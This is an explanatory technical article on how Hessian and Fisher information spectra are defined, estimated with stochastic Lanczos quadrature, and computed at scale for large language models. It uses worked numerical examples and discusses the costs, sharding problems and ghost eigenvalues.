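# Hessian and Fisher spectra measured in transformers and large language models

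## What do the Hessian and the Fisher information describe in a language model?

A language model is a function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training changes until the probabilities fit a large body of text. The Hessian and the Fisher information are square matrices with one row and one column per weight. The Hessian describes how the model's error curves when the weights change slightly, and the Fisher information describes how far the model's predictions shift. Both are old tools of optimisation and statistics, but until recently almost nobody could examine them for large language models. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues for open models with up to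 100 billion parameters.

### The loss and its second derivatives

Suppose the training text has $N$ positions. At position $n$ the model sees the context $x_n$ and gives probability $p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)$ to the token $y_n$ that actually comes next, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The next-token cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n).$$

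The loss is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and about 1.39 if it gives each one a probability of 1/4.

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of first derivatives of the loss, one per weight, and training repeatedly steps against it. The Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j$, the rate at which the slope in weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. For a small displacement $d$ of the weights,

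$$L(\theta+d)\approx L(\theta)+\nabla L^\top d+\tfrac12\,d^\top H d .$$

Where the gradient is close to zero, the last term decides what a small step does to the loss.

A loss with two weights shows most of what matters. Take $L(a,b)=(ab-1)^2$, which is a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, an input of 1 and a target of 1. Its Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2b^2 & 4ab-2\\ 4ab-2 & 2a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

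and at $a=b=1$ all four entries equal 2. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, $Hv=\lambda v$, and the stretching factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalues are 4, in the direction $(1,1)$, and 0, in the direction $(1,-1)$. With the gradient at zero, a step of length $\varepsilon$ along an eigenvector changes the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda\varepsilon^2$. A step of 0.1 along $(1,1)$ should therefore cost 0.02, and it really costs 0.0214. The same step along $(1,-1)$ should cost nothing and really costs 0.000025.

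The flat direction is tangent to the curve $ab=1$, on which the loss is exactly zero. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the network's output unchanged. A straight step leaves the curve slightly, so the loss grows as $\varepsilon^4/4$. A zero eigenvalue thus means only that the quadratic term vanishes in that direction. The loss $a^2+b^4$ also has a zero eigenvalue at its minimum, but that minimum is a single point, not part of a curve of equally good solutions. The Hessian at one point is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases.

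At $a=2$, $b=\tfrac12$ the network's output is the same as before, but the eigenvalues are 8.5 and 0, so the largest eigenvalue depends on the individual weights and not only on the output. At $a=b=0$ the gradient is zero and the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The loss curves downwards in the direction with the negative eigenvalue, so this is a saddle point and training could still descend from it.

The set of all eigenvalues is the matrix's spectrum. Their sum is the trace, which also equals the sum of the diagonal entries (4 in the example at $a=b=1$). The number of non-zero eigenvalues is the rank (1 in the example). For a large matrix, researchers work with the spectral density, the share of eigenvalues at each value. With $n$ weights it is $\phi(t)=\frac1n\sum_i\delta(t-\lambda_i)$, which has a spike of area $1/n$ at every eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. People usually smooth the spikes before plotting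 them.

A parameter block is one named group of weights, such as the query matrix or the MLP matrix of one layer, and its Hessian consists of the rows and columns of the full Hessian for those weights. Many methods use the block-diagonal approximation, which keeps only these blocks and sets every second derivative between different blocks to zero. In the two-weight example, where each layer is a block of one weight, the approximation replaces the eigenvalues 4 and 0 with 2 and 2, so the flat direction disappears and the steep direction loses half its curvature.

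### Gauss-Newton, Fisher and empirical Fisher

A language model does not produce probabilities directly. It produces one score per token, the logit $z_j$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The chain rule then splits the Hessian into two parts:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n J_n^\top S_n J_n}_{\text{Gauss-Newton matrix }G}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n\sum_j\big(p_{n,j}-\mathbf 1[j=y_n]\big)\nabla^2 z_{n,j}}_{\text{residual term}} .$$

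$J_n$ contains the first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. $S_n$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. For a single position the loss is $-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Differentiating once gives $p$ minus a vector with a 1 at the correct token, and differentiating again gives

$$S=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top .$$

This expression does not depend on the correct token. $S$ is a covariance matrix, so neither $S$ nor $G$ can have a negative eigenvalue, and all negative curvature in a language model's loss comes from the residual term. In the two-weight example, the residual term is $2(ab-1)$ times the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. It is zero at $a=b=1$ and makes up the whole Hessian at the saddle $a=b=0$.

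The Fisher information starts from a different question: how much do the predictions change? Let $g=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of one output. Then

$$F=\frac1N\sum_n \mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\big[g\,g^\top\big],$$

where the average runs over outputs that the model itself would produce. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, sets out what this measures. If the weights move by a small $d$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) is $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$, plus terms of third order. Martens also proves that $F$ and $G$ are the same matrix for a family of losses that includes softmax with cross-entropy. For a language model, then, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher information are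 one object under two names, as long as the softmax counts as part of the loss.

The empirical Fisher averages the same products $gg^\top$ as the Fisher, but uses the token in the data instead of tokens drawn from the model. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In logit space, both matrices are then multiples of $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$. For the Fisher, the multiple is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. For the empirical Fisher, it is 0.01 when the text contains the likely token and 0.81 when it contains the unlikely one. If the tokens occur as often as the model predicts, these average to 0.09 too. But if the likely token occurs 95% of the time, the average is 0.05, little more than half the Fisher.

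The two matrices also differ in rank. An empirical Fisher computed on 1,000 positions has at most 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues, however large the model. The Fisher computed on the same positions can have up to 1,000 × (vocabulary size − 1), or about 50 million for a vocabulary of 50,000. In a model with 7 billion weights, more than 99% of the Fisher's eigenvalues are still exactly zero because the sample is small.

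### When the matrices agree

The Hessian equals the Fisher information whenever the residual term vanishes, which can happen in two ways. First, the model may predict every token correctly with certainty, so that each factor $p_{n,j}-\mathbf 1[j=y_n]$ is zero. This does not happen on ordinary text, because most contexts allow several continuations. Second, the model's probabilities $p_j$ may match the true probabilities $q_j$ of the tokens that could follow a given context. Averaging the residual term over those tokens, weighted by $q_j$, turns the factors into $p_j-q_j$, which are zero when the probabilities match. A good language model comes close to this on text like its training data, but there is less reason to expect it on other text.

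Martens also takes the Hessian and $G$ to coincide, wherever the Hessian exists, in networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. This is right for weights within one layer but not for pairs of weights in different layers. The two-weight network is linear, yet the mixed second derivative of $ab$ is 1. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) states the general caveat that mixed curvature can remain in the weights after the residual has vanished at the level of activations. Transformers are further from the linear case, since attention multiplies queries by keys. Still, the gap between the Hessian and $G$ may be modest in practice. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024), a study of an optimiser, cites earlier measurements in which the Gauss-Newton part stayed close to the full Hessian during training.

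The empirical Fisher is less well justified as an approximation to the Hessian, and researchers disagree about when it is valid. Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024), in *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*, treat it as approximately the Hessian for a converged pretrained model and use it to study BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, had argued that the approximation also needs a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data to find it. They fitted misspecified logistic regressions in which the empirical Fisher was badly wrong at the minimum even with plentiful data. Those models classified at least 85% of cases correctly, against 73% for the well-specified one, so high accuracy is no evidence that a model can represent the true distribution.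 Kunstner and colleagues' argument seems stronger, since Sharma and colleagues' derivation assumes that the model's distribution matches the data's, which convergence alone does not guarantee. Replacing the label with one token sampled from the model's prediction gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

### The picture from image networks

The terms used to describe these spectra come from work on small image classifiers. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed every eigenvalue of a network with about 5,000 weights. They found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers far from it. When they trained on 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of artificial data, the number of outliers matched the number of classes exactly. Enlarging the network changed only the bulk. Ghorbani,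 Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, studied image networks with more than ten million weights. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start and disappeared within the first 1% of training steps. Outliers then appeared quickly, except in networks with batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations using statistics of the current batch), where they were almost absent. Papyan, in *Measuring the Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians*, split the Hessian of a network with 28 million weights into its Gauss-Newton and residual terms. The outliers came from the Gauss-Newton term, and the bulk, including its negative eigenvalues, came from the residual term.

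As late as October 2026, Arjevani's *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* describes bulk and outliers as a persistent pattern. It derives the pattern from a hidden symmetry that real networks break slightly, and its applications include transformers. The rule for counting outliers is harder to apply to language models. For $C$ classes, *DOME* (2025), a paper on filtering sharp directions out of gradients, gives (after Papyan) about $C$ large outliers and on the order of $C^2$ outliers in all. A language model's classes are its tokens, so a vocabulary of 50,000 would allow 2.5 billion outliers. That is more than a third of the spectrum of a 7-billion-parameter model, too many to describe as "a few isolated eigenvalues".

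### What people want the spectra for

The oldest use is choosing step sizes. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so it diverges once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2. In the two-weight example that happens at $\eta=0.5$.

Compression relies on the same quadratic approximation, as Granziol (2025) explains in *HessFormer*. To store weights with fewer bits, one method rounds each weight up or down so that $\tfrac12 d^\top Hd$ stays small, where $d$ is the total rounding error. To delete weights, a 1993 method called the optimal brain surgeon estimates that removing weight $w_q$ raises the loss by $w_q^2/\big(2(H^{-1})_{qq}\big)$ after the other weights have adjusted. This estimate can be far too low, because it treats a curved flat direction as a straight line. In the two-weight example, $H$ has no inverse,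 so one adds a small damping term, say 0.01, to the diagonal. The formula then predicts that deleting $a$ raises the loss by about 0.01. The actual increase is 1, because no value of $b$ helps when $a=0$.

Influence functions estimate how the weights would have differed if a training example had counted for more. They also need the inverse, because the estimate is $-H^{-1}\nabla L$, with the gradient taken on that example. In practice people use $H+\mu I$ in place of $H$, for some damping $\mu$. Along any eigenvector whose eigenvalue is much smaller than $\mu$, the estimate then depends on $\mu$ and hardly on the model's curvature. It therefore matters how much of the spectrum lies below $\mu$.

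The last use is measuring complexity. A solution surrounded by a large region of low loss needs less precision to specify. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) cites work linking a small Hessian norm to solutions that generalise. One reason for caution is that the curvature changed from 4 to 8.5 along the curve $ab=1$ while the function stayed the same. Zero eigenvalues are a separate problem because they make the quadratic estimate of the region's volume infinite. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, measures that volume without assuming that the loss is quadratic.

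The Hessian of a large language model is too large to store. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has about $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, which would take up nearly 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. Computing the eigenvalues of an explicit $n\times n$ matrix also takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. However, a computer can multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector without forming the matrix, using about as much compute as a few gradient computations. Lanczos methods estimate the spectrum from a few dozen such products, or fewer.

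## How is the spectrum of a matrix too large to store estimated?

The usual method is stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ), which multiplies a random vector by the Hessian up to about a hundred times and uses the results to build a matrix small enough to handle on a laptop. The eigenvalues of this small matrix, each with a weight, approximate the full spectrum. The account below assumes exact arithmetic, but in practice rounding errors disturb the procedure and can produce false duplicate eigenvalues.

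### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$:

$$Hv=\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\nabla L(\theta+rv)\Big|_{r=0}.$$

Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, turned this identity into an algorithm by differentiating every equation of backpropagation with respect to $r$. The algorithm computes $Hv$ exactly, in time and memory proportional to the number of weights $n$, whereas multiplying by a stored matrix takes $n^2$ operations. Pearlmutter credits Werbos with an equivalent method from 1988, now known as double backpropagation. In that method, one backpropagation computes $\nabla L$, and a second computes the gradient of the scalar $v\cdot\nabla L$, which is $Hv$ because $v$ is fixed.

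For the earlier two-weight loss $(ab-1)^2$ and $v=(1,1)$, the dot product of the gradient with $v$ is $2(ab-1)(a+b)$. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $2b(a+b)+2(ab-1)$, which equals 4 at $a=b=1$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is also 4 there. So $Hv=(4,4)=4v$, which agrees with the eigenvalue of 4 in that direction.

One can also approximate the product from two ordinary gradients:

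$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives 4.02 in each entry instead of 4. A one-sided version, which compares $\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)$ with $\nabla L(\theta)$, gives 4.62. The two-sided error shrinks as $\varepsilon^2$ and the one-sided error as $\varepsilon$, but rounding limits how small $\varepsilon$ can usefully be.

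The finite-difference approximation is useful for very large models because their weights are spread over many GPUs. According to Granziol and Juarev, standard routines for the exact product typically force the GPUs to gather the full set of weights. With finite differences, each GPU shifts its own share of the weights by $\varepsilon v$, takes part in a normal gradient computation, then repeats both steps with a shift of $-\varepsilon v$ from the original weights. Optimised code also doesn't always support double backpropagation. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had to use a plain implementation of attention because the faster Flash Attention did not support Hessian-vector products.

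### What one random vector measures

Let $q_1,\dots,q_n$ be the eigenvectors of $H$, with length 1 and at right angles to each other. Draw a vector $v$ of length 1 in a random direction, called a probe, and write it as $v=\sum_i c_iq_i$. The squares $c_i^2$ add up to 1, and

$$v^\top Hv=\sum_i c_i^2\lambda_i .$$

All directions are equally likely, so each $c_i^2$ is $1/n$ on average, and the average of $v^\top Hv$ over many probes approaches the trace divided by $n$. This is Hutchinson's estimate. It also works if the entries of $v$ are $\pm1/\sqrt n$ with random signs. In the two-weight example, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives 4 and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ gives 0. Their average is 2, which is the trace, 4, divided by $n=2$.

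The same argument applies to any function of the eigenvalues. If the function is 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, its average is the share of eigenvalues below the threshold. Each probe therefore gives a copy of the spectrum in which eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ has weight $c_i^2$ instead of $1/n$.

The number of probes needed depends on the share of eigenvalues being estimated. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2021) derives the exact distribution of the error. If a share $p$ of the eigenvalues lies below the threshold, one probe estimates $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/(n+2)}$. For a model with 7 billion weights and $p=10\%$, that is about 0.0005 percentage points, so one probe is enough. For a single eigenvalue, however, $p=1/n$ and the standard deviation is about 1.4 times $p$. Averaging ten probes reduces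 it only to about 0.45 times $p$. A single probe can therefore measure the bulk of a large model's spectrum but cannot count individual outliers.

### The Lanczos recurrence

The $c_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are unknown, but a program can compute $v$, $Hv$, $H^2v$ and so on. The dot product of $H^iv$ and $H^jv$ is $\sum_k c_k^2\lambda_k^{\,i+j}$, which is a moment of the reweighted spectrum (the average of a power of its eigenvalues). Pearlmutter pointed to a 1989 algorithm by Skilling that reconstructs the spectrum's shape from such moments. Computing the moments directly from these vectors is numerically fragile, because the vectors all turn towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The Lanczos algorithm gets the same information from vectors that stay at right angles to each other.

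It starts with $q_1=v$ (from here on, $q_k$ means the $k$-th Lanczos vector and no longer an eigenvector). At step $k$ it computes $Hq_k$ and the number $\alpha_k=q_k^\top Hq_k$. It then subtracts the parts of $Hq_k$ that point along $q_k$ and $q_{k-1}$:

$$\beta_{k+1}q_{k+1}=Hq_k-\alpha_kq_k-\beta_kq_{k-1}.$$

Here $\beta_{k+1}$ is the length of what remains, and dividing by it gives the next vector. Because $H$ is symmetric, the remainder is already at right angles to all earlier vectors, so the recurrence only needs the last two. After $m$ steps the numbers fill a small matrix that is zero except on the diagonal and next to it:

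$$T_m=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1&\beta_2&&\\ \beta_2&\alpha_2&\ddots&\\ &\ddots&\ddots&\beta_m\\ &&\beta_m&\alpha_m\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ of $T_m$ are the Ritz values. Each has a Ritz weight $\omega_j$, the square of the first entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector of $T_m$. Because the first Lanczos vector is the probe, $\omega_j$ measures how much of the probe lies along the corresponding approximate eigenvector of the full matrix, just as $c_i^2$ does for a true eigenvector. The weights add up to 1.

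### A 1000 × 1000 example

Let $H$ be a diagonal matrix with 1,000 rows, one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0. Let every entry of the probe be $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.0316$.

The product $Hq_1$ has 3.162 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere, so $\alpha_1=0.0316\times3.162=0.1$. If the algorithm stopped here, $T_1$ would be the single number 0.1, with weight 1. This number is the mean of the eigenvalues but is not itself an eigenvalue.

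Subtracting $0.1\,q_1$ leaves a vector with squared length $10-0.01=9.99$, so $\beta_2^2=9.99$ and $\beta_2\approx3.161$. After division by $\beta_2$, the vector $q_2$ has 0.9995 in its first entry and about −0.001 in the others. Then $\alpha_2=100\times0.9995^2=99.9$, and

$$T_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&3.161\\3.161&99.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is 100 and the determinant is $0.1\times99.9-9.99=0$, so the Ritz values are 0 and 100. The eigenvector for the Ritz value 100 is proportional to $(0.0316,\,1)$. After scaling this vector to length 1, the square of its first entry is 0.001, which is the weight of the Ritz value 100. The weights sum to 1, so the Ritz value 0 has weight 0.999. At a third step the remainder would be exactly zero, and the algorithm would stop. Two multiplications recover the whole spectrum because it contains only two distinct values.

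A Ritz weight estimates a share of the spectrum, so multiplying it by the number of parameters gives an estimated number of eigenvalues. In this example, that gives $0.001\times1000=1$ eigenvalue at 100 and $0.999\times1000=999$ at 0. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a Ritz weight of one millionth corresponds to 7,000 eigenvalues, and a single eigenvalue corresponds to a weight of about $1.4\times10^{-10}$.

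The count came out to exactly 1 partly because of the convenient choice of probe. If the first entry had been 0.05, the Ritz values would still have been 0 and 100, but the weight at 100 would have been 0.0025, giving an estimate of 2.5 eigenvalues. The choice of probe has little effect on the estimated positions of well-separated eigenvalues but a large effect on their estimated counts.

### Why the ends come out first

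In general $m$ steps are not enough to recover everything. As Ghorbani and colleagues explain, the Ritz values and weights reproduce the average of every polynomial up to degree $2m-1$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^m\omega_j\theta_j^{\,p}=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2\lambda_i^{\,p},\qquad p=0,1,\dots,2m-1,$$

and no other rule with $m$ points can guarantee a higher degree. So $m$ multiplications fix $2m$ moments, and any two spectra that share those moments look identical to the method.

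If the 999 zeros in the example are replaced with values spaced evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, two Lanczos steps with the same probe return Ritz values of 99.9997 and about −0.0000007, with practically the same weights as before. The large eigenvalue is correct to within 0.0004%, but the other 999, of which 499 are negative and 499 positive, are represented by a single Ritz value next to zero. This happens because the eigenvalue of 100 contributes $0.001\times100^3=1000$ to the third moment, while all the others together contribute less than 0.000001. No set of points can match that moment without one near 100, but the small eigenvalues could be almost anywhere in their interval without changing it noticeably.

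Chen and colleagues describe the same behaviour for any tight cluster far from the other eigenvalues, where the method places one point in the cluster until $m$ is large enough to resolve its inside. They also give an error bound that can be computed without knowing the true spectrum. At any threshold, the share of eigenvalues that the Ritz weights place below it differs from the share in the probe's reweighted spectrum by at most the largest Ritz weight. In the modified example the bound is 0.999, which is too loose to be informative, and the real error just below the merged point is about 0.5. A slightly sharper version of the bound was informative for ResNet20, a small image network. With 99% probability, between 94% and 99% of its Hessian's eigenvalues lay between −0.1 and 0.1.

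Their error bound, known before the computation, is much weaker. It uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance the estimated eigenvalues must move to match the true ones. For a matrix with 7 billion rows, one probe and 241 steps keep this error below 5% of the range between the smallest and largest eigenvalue, with 99% probability. If the range is 100, that 5% is 5, which is 500 times the largest of the small eigenvalues in the example. Estimates are often far better than the bound, which is of little use near zero. The bound does indicate that, for a large model, extra steps improve the estimate of the bulk and extra probes hardly help.

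A short Lanczos run may be enough if only the largest eigenvalues matter. *Computing the eigenspectrum of the Hessian of a Neural Network*, a tutorial for the linear-algebra library CoLA, estimates the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues of an image network with 11,173,962 weights from 30 Lanczos steps, which take about 15 minutes.

### From points to a density

The output for one probe is a list of $m$ points with weights. To draw a curve, one replaces each point with a narrow Gaussian and averages over $s$ probes:

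$$\hat\phi_\sigma(t)=\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_j^{(i)}\,\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(t-\theta_j^{(i)})^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

*PyHessian* (2019), a software library for neural-network Hessians, uses this procedure. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the procedure on an image classifier with 15,910 weights, small enough to compute every eigenvalue. With ten probes, 90 steps and $\sigma^2=10^{-5}$, the area between the estimated and exact smoothed curves was 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison for a GPT model with 75,000 weights and also found close agreement. To justify using ten probes and 100 steps, they cite an error below $10^{-14}$ that Ghorbani and colleagues reported. But that figure covers only the Lanczos error for a fixed probe and a fixed $\sigma$, and Zhang and colleagues chose $\sigma$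 by eye.

A smoothed curve cannot separate eigenvalues that are closer together than about $\sigma$, and a smaller $\sigma$ requires more steps. Smoothing can also make negative eigenvalues appear where there are none. For the matrix with 999 eigenvalues of exactly zero, half the area of the bulk would lie to the left of zero, although the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. To estimate how many eigenvalues fall in a range, it is safer to add up the Ritz weights directly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *WinQ* for a version of LLaMA-3 with about a billion weights, during training at 3-bit precision. They treat every Ritz value between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero, and the total weight in that window rises from 7% to 41% over 80,000 training steps. The final share would be roughly 400 million eigenvalues, which are near zero but not necessarily equal to it.

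### One block, or the Fisher instead of the Hessian

The recurrence works for any symmetric matrix that a program can multiply by. To estimate the spectrum of one parameter block, the program uses a probe with random entries for the block's parameters and zeros everywhere else, and keeps only the block's entries after each multiplication. In the two-weight example, the block for $a$ alone has the probe $(1,0)$, the product is $(2,2)$, and keeping the first entry gives the block's only eigenvalue, 2. Multiplying the spectrum's weights by the number of parameters in the block, not in the model, converts them to eigenvalue counts.

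At one position, the product of the Gauss-Newton matrix with a vector $v$ is $J^\top SJv$, which a program evaluates from right to left. It first computes $u=Jv$, the rate at which the logits change as the weights move along $v$. It then computes $Su$, whose entry for token $j$ is $p_j\big(u_j-\sum_kp_ku_k\big)$, so it doesn't need to store $S$, which has an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Finally, it multiplies by $J^\top$ with an ordinary backpropagation that starts from $Su$. Granziol and Juarev credit Schraudolph (2002) with efficient products of this kind. The Fisher information of a language model is the same matrix, so the same routine computes its products.

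For the empirical Fisher, only the middle step changes. $(e-p)\big((e-p)\cdot u\big)$ replaces $Su$, where $e$ is the vector with a 1 at the token in the data and zeros elsewhere. The residual term of the Hessian is $H-G$, so its product with $v$ is $Hv-Gv$, and the same method can estimate its spectrum.

### What it costs

Each Lanczos step needs one Hessian-vector product, and each product costs about two gradient computations over the chosen data. For $s$ probes and $m$ steps,

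$$\text{time}\approx s\times m\times 2\times(\text{time for one gradient pass}).$$

The matrix-vector product takes nearly all the time in a Lanczos step. Granziol and Juarev timed a step on a model with 7 billion parameters at 24.30 seconds, of which the product took 23.99. Finding the eigenvalues of the tridiagonal matrix $T_m$ takes negligible time.

Ten probes of 100 steps therefore require 2,000 gradient passes, and each pass takes longer with more data. Zhang and colleagues calculated the time for GPT-2, with 125 million parameters and a training set of 9 billion tokens. One matrix-vector product over all the data would take about nine days on eight A100 GPUs, so the full estimate would take 9,000 days. They used 245,760 tokens instead, which means their result is an estimate for a sample of the data. Computing the full spectrum and the spectra of selected blocks still took about seven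 days on one A100.

They also tried a faster version, with one probe, ten steps, smaller batches and half of the blocks. Ten steps need only 20 gradient passes, and the run took 20 seconds on the 40-million-parameter version they trained of BERT, an older language model. Like the full version, it showed much larger differences between blocks in BERT than in an image network. Their explanation is that ten steps estimate the middle eigenvalues only coarsely, but the differences between blocks depend mostly on the extreme ones.

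## What limits these estimates for models with billions of parameters?

A model with 70 billion parameters does not fit on one GPU, unlike the 40-million-parameter BERT. Its weights take up 280 gigabytes in the standard 32-bit floating point format (float32), and the GPUs that Granziol used for the HessFormer software hold 140 gigabytes each. People therefore spread the weights over several GPUs, but the usual software for doing so does not support the exact Hessian-vector product. Rounding errors limit one of the workarounds and also make Lanczos return the same eigenvalue several times. The spectrum also depends on the text used to compute it, and large runs can use only a small sample of text.

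### Why double backpropagation fails on sharded weights

Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), part of the PyTorch library, is the usual tool for training a model that is too large for one GPU. Each GPU permanently stores only its own share of every layer's weights. It collects the other shares before computing with a layer and deletes them afterwards. Each GPU works on different text, so after backpropagation the GPUs add up their gradients and each keeps only the part for its own weights. The current version, documented in PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), carries out these exchanges with hooks, which are small functions that run automatically before and after each pass.

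Double backpropagation differentiates the gradient, so it needs a record of how the gradient was computed. For the loss $(ab-1)^2$ at $a=b=1$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $2b(ab-1)=0$, and differentiating it again requires a record that this 0 came from $a$ and $b$ through that formula. PyTorch can keep such a record, called the autograd graph. According to Granziol, FSDP's hooks add up the gradients outside the graph and then clear the gradient from the weights, which leaves gradient values without this record. PyTorch's developers acknowledge the problem in *Source code for torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_sharded_data_parallel* and attribute it to the way FSDP registers its hooks.

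HessFormer avoids FSDP by using the "auto" setting in the Hugging Face Transformers library, which puts whole layers on different GPUs and leaves the computation graph intact. Hugging Face intended this setting for running models, not training them, so Granziol checked it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training on four 24-gigabyte GPUs and on a single large one gave losses that differed by about $10^{-6}$ and nearly identical estimated Hessian spectra. The method is slow because only the GPU with the current layer works at any moment.

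Granziol and Juarev keep FSDP and use the finite differences described earlier, so they never differentiate the gradient. Their algorithm shifts the weights by $+\varepsilon v$, then by $-2\varepsilon v$, then by $+\varepsilon v$ to restore them. It subtracts the second gradient from the first in the same memory. The GPUs exchange at most one number more than in two ordinary gradient computations.

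On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and eight GPUs, this method took 22.2 seconds per product, against 89.6 seconds for HessFormer. These times are not directly comparable, because the batch sizes were 80 and 32. The method also runs faster on more GPUs. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, going from one GPU to eight cut the time from 12.4 to 2.2 seconds, and for the 32-billion-parameter model, adding a second eight-GPU machine cut it from 9.4 to 5.2 seconds. If a model fits on one GPU, however, FSDP is slower than ordinary data parallelism, by about 35% in Granziol and Juarev's rough estimate for deep transformers.

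Granziol reports that a HessFormer run took three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. He multiplies this by 20 Hessian-vector products to get 480 GPU-hours, which suggests that a "run" is a single product. A ten-step spectrum would then take 240 GPU-hours. Including failed starts, analysis and smaller experiments, the whole project used about 1,440 GPU-hours.

### Ghost eigenvalues

In exact arithmetic, every new Lanczos vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, but rounding errors break this property. For the earlier matrix with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0, the remainder after two steps should be exactly zero. Float32 numbers near 100 are about $7.6\times10^{-6}$ apart, so the subtraction typically leaves an error of roughly that size in the first entry and much smaller errors in the others. If the program continues, it divides the remainder by its length, which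 turns the rounding error into a unit-length third vector. This vector points almost exactly along the eigenvector for 100 that the algorithm has already found. $T_3$ then has two eigenvalues near 100, although the matrix has only one. The duplicate is called a ghost eigenvalue.

Ghost eigenvalues distort an estimate of the spectral density less than they distort a count of eigenvalues. *Numerical Stability of Lanczos Methods* reports clusters of these near-duplicates, including one with four values that differed by about $10^{-8}$ after 160 steps.

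The weights of the copies added up to the weight of the single true eigenvalue, so the share of the spectrum at that position stayed correct. Chen and colleagues also point to older error analyses that explain why SLQ works without correction. But anyone who counts outliers by counting Ritz values will also count the ghost copies.

Each ghost also uses up a multiplication. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature* (2022) tests a matrix with exponentially spaced eigenvalues, on which Lanczos quickly loses orthogonality and the estimated spectrum converges more slowly. Another of its tests showed no such problem, so the damage depends on the spectrum. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) describes the same delay for the conjugate gradient method, which uses Lanczos vectors to solve linear systems such as the one in influence functions. The error in conjugate gradient also stops shrinking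 at some level, no matter how many more steps are run.

Re-orthogonalisation fixes this by storing all earlier Lanczos vectors and subtracting from each new vector its components along them. Granziol ran 25 steps with and without it on the model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without it, the range of the spectrum and the shape of the bulk stayed the same, but several ghost eigenvalues appeared. He therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps and often uses 10 for very large models.

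Researchers who skip re-orthogonalisation do so to save memory, because it requires storing earlier Lanczos vectors. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each vector takes 280 gigabytes in float32, so ten take 2.8 terabytes. Granziol's machine had 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory and 2 terabytes of main memory. Re-orthogonalisation adds little computing time. In an eight-step run with it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Granziol and Juarev found that everything except the Hessian-vector products added only 1.8%. They also halved the memory needed by storing the vectors in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of float32 but far fewer digits, and the spectrum of Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) hardly changed. For their run on OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters, they still kept only the most recent vectors and stopped after ten steps.

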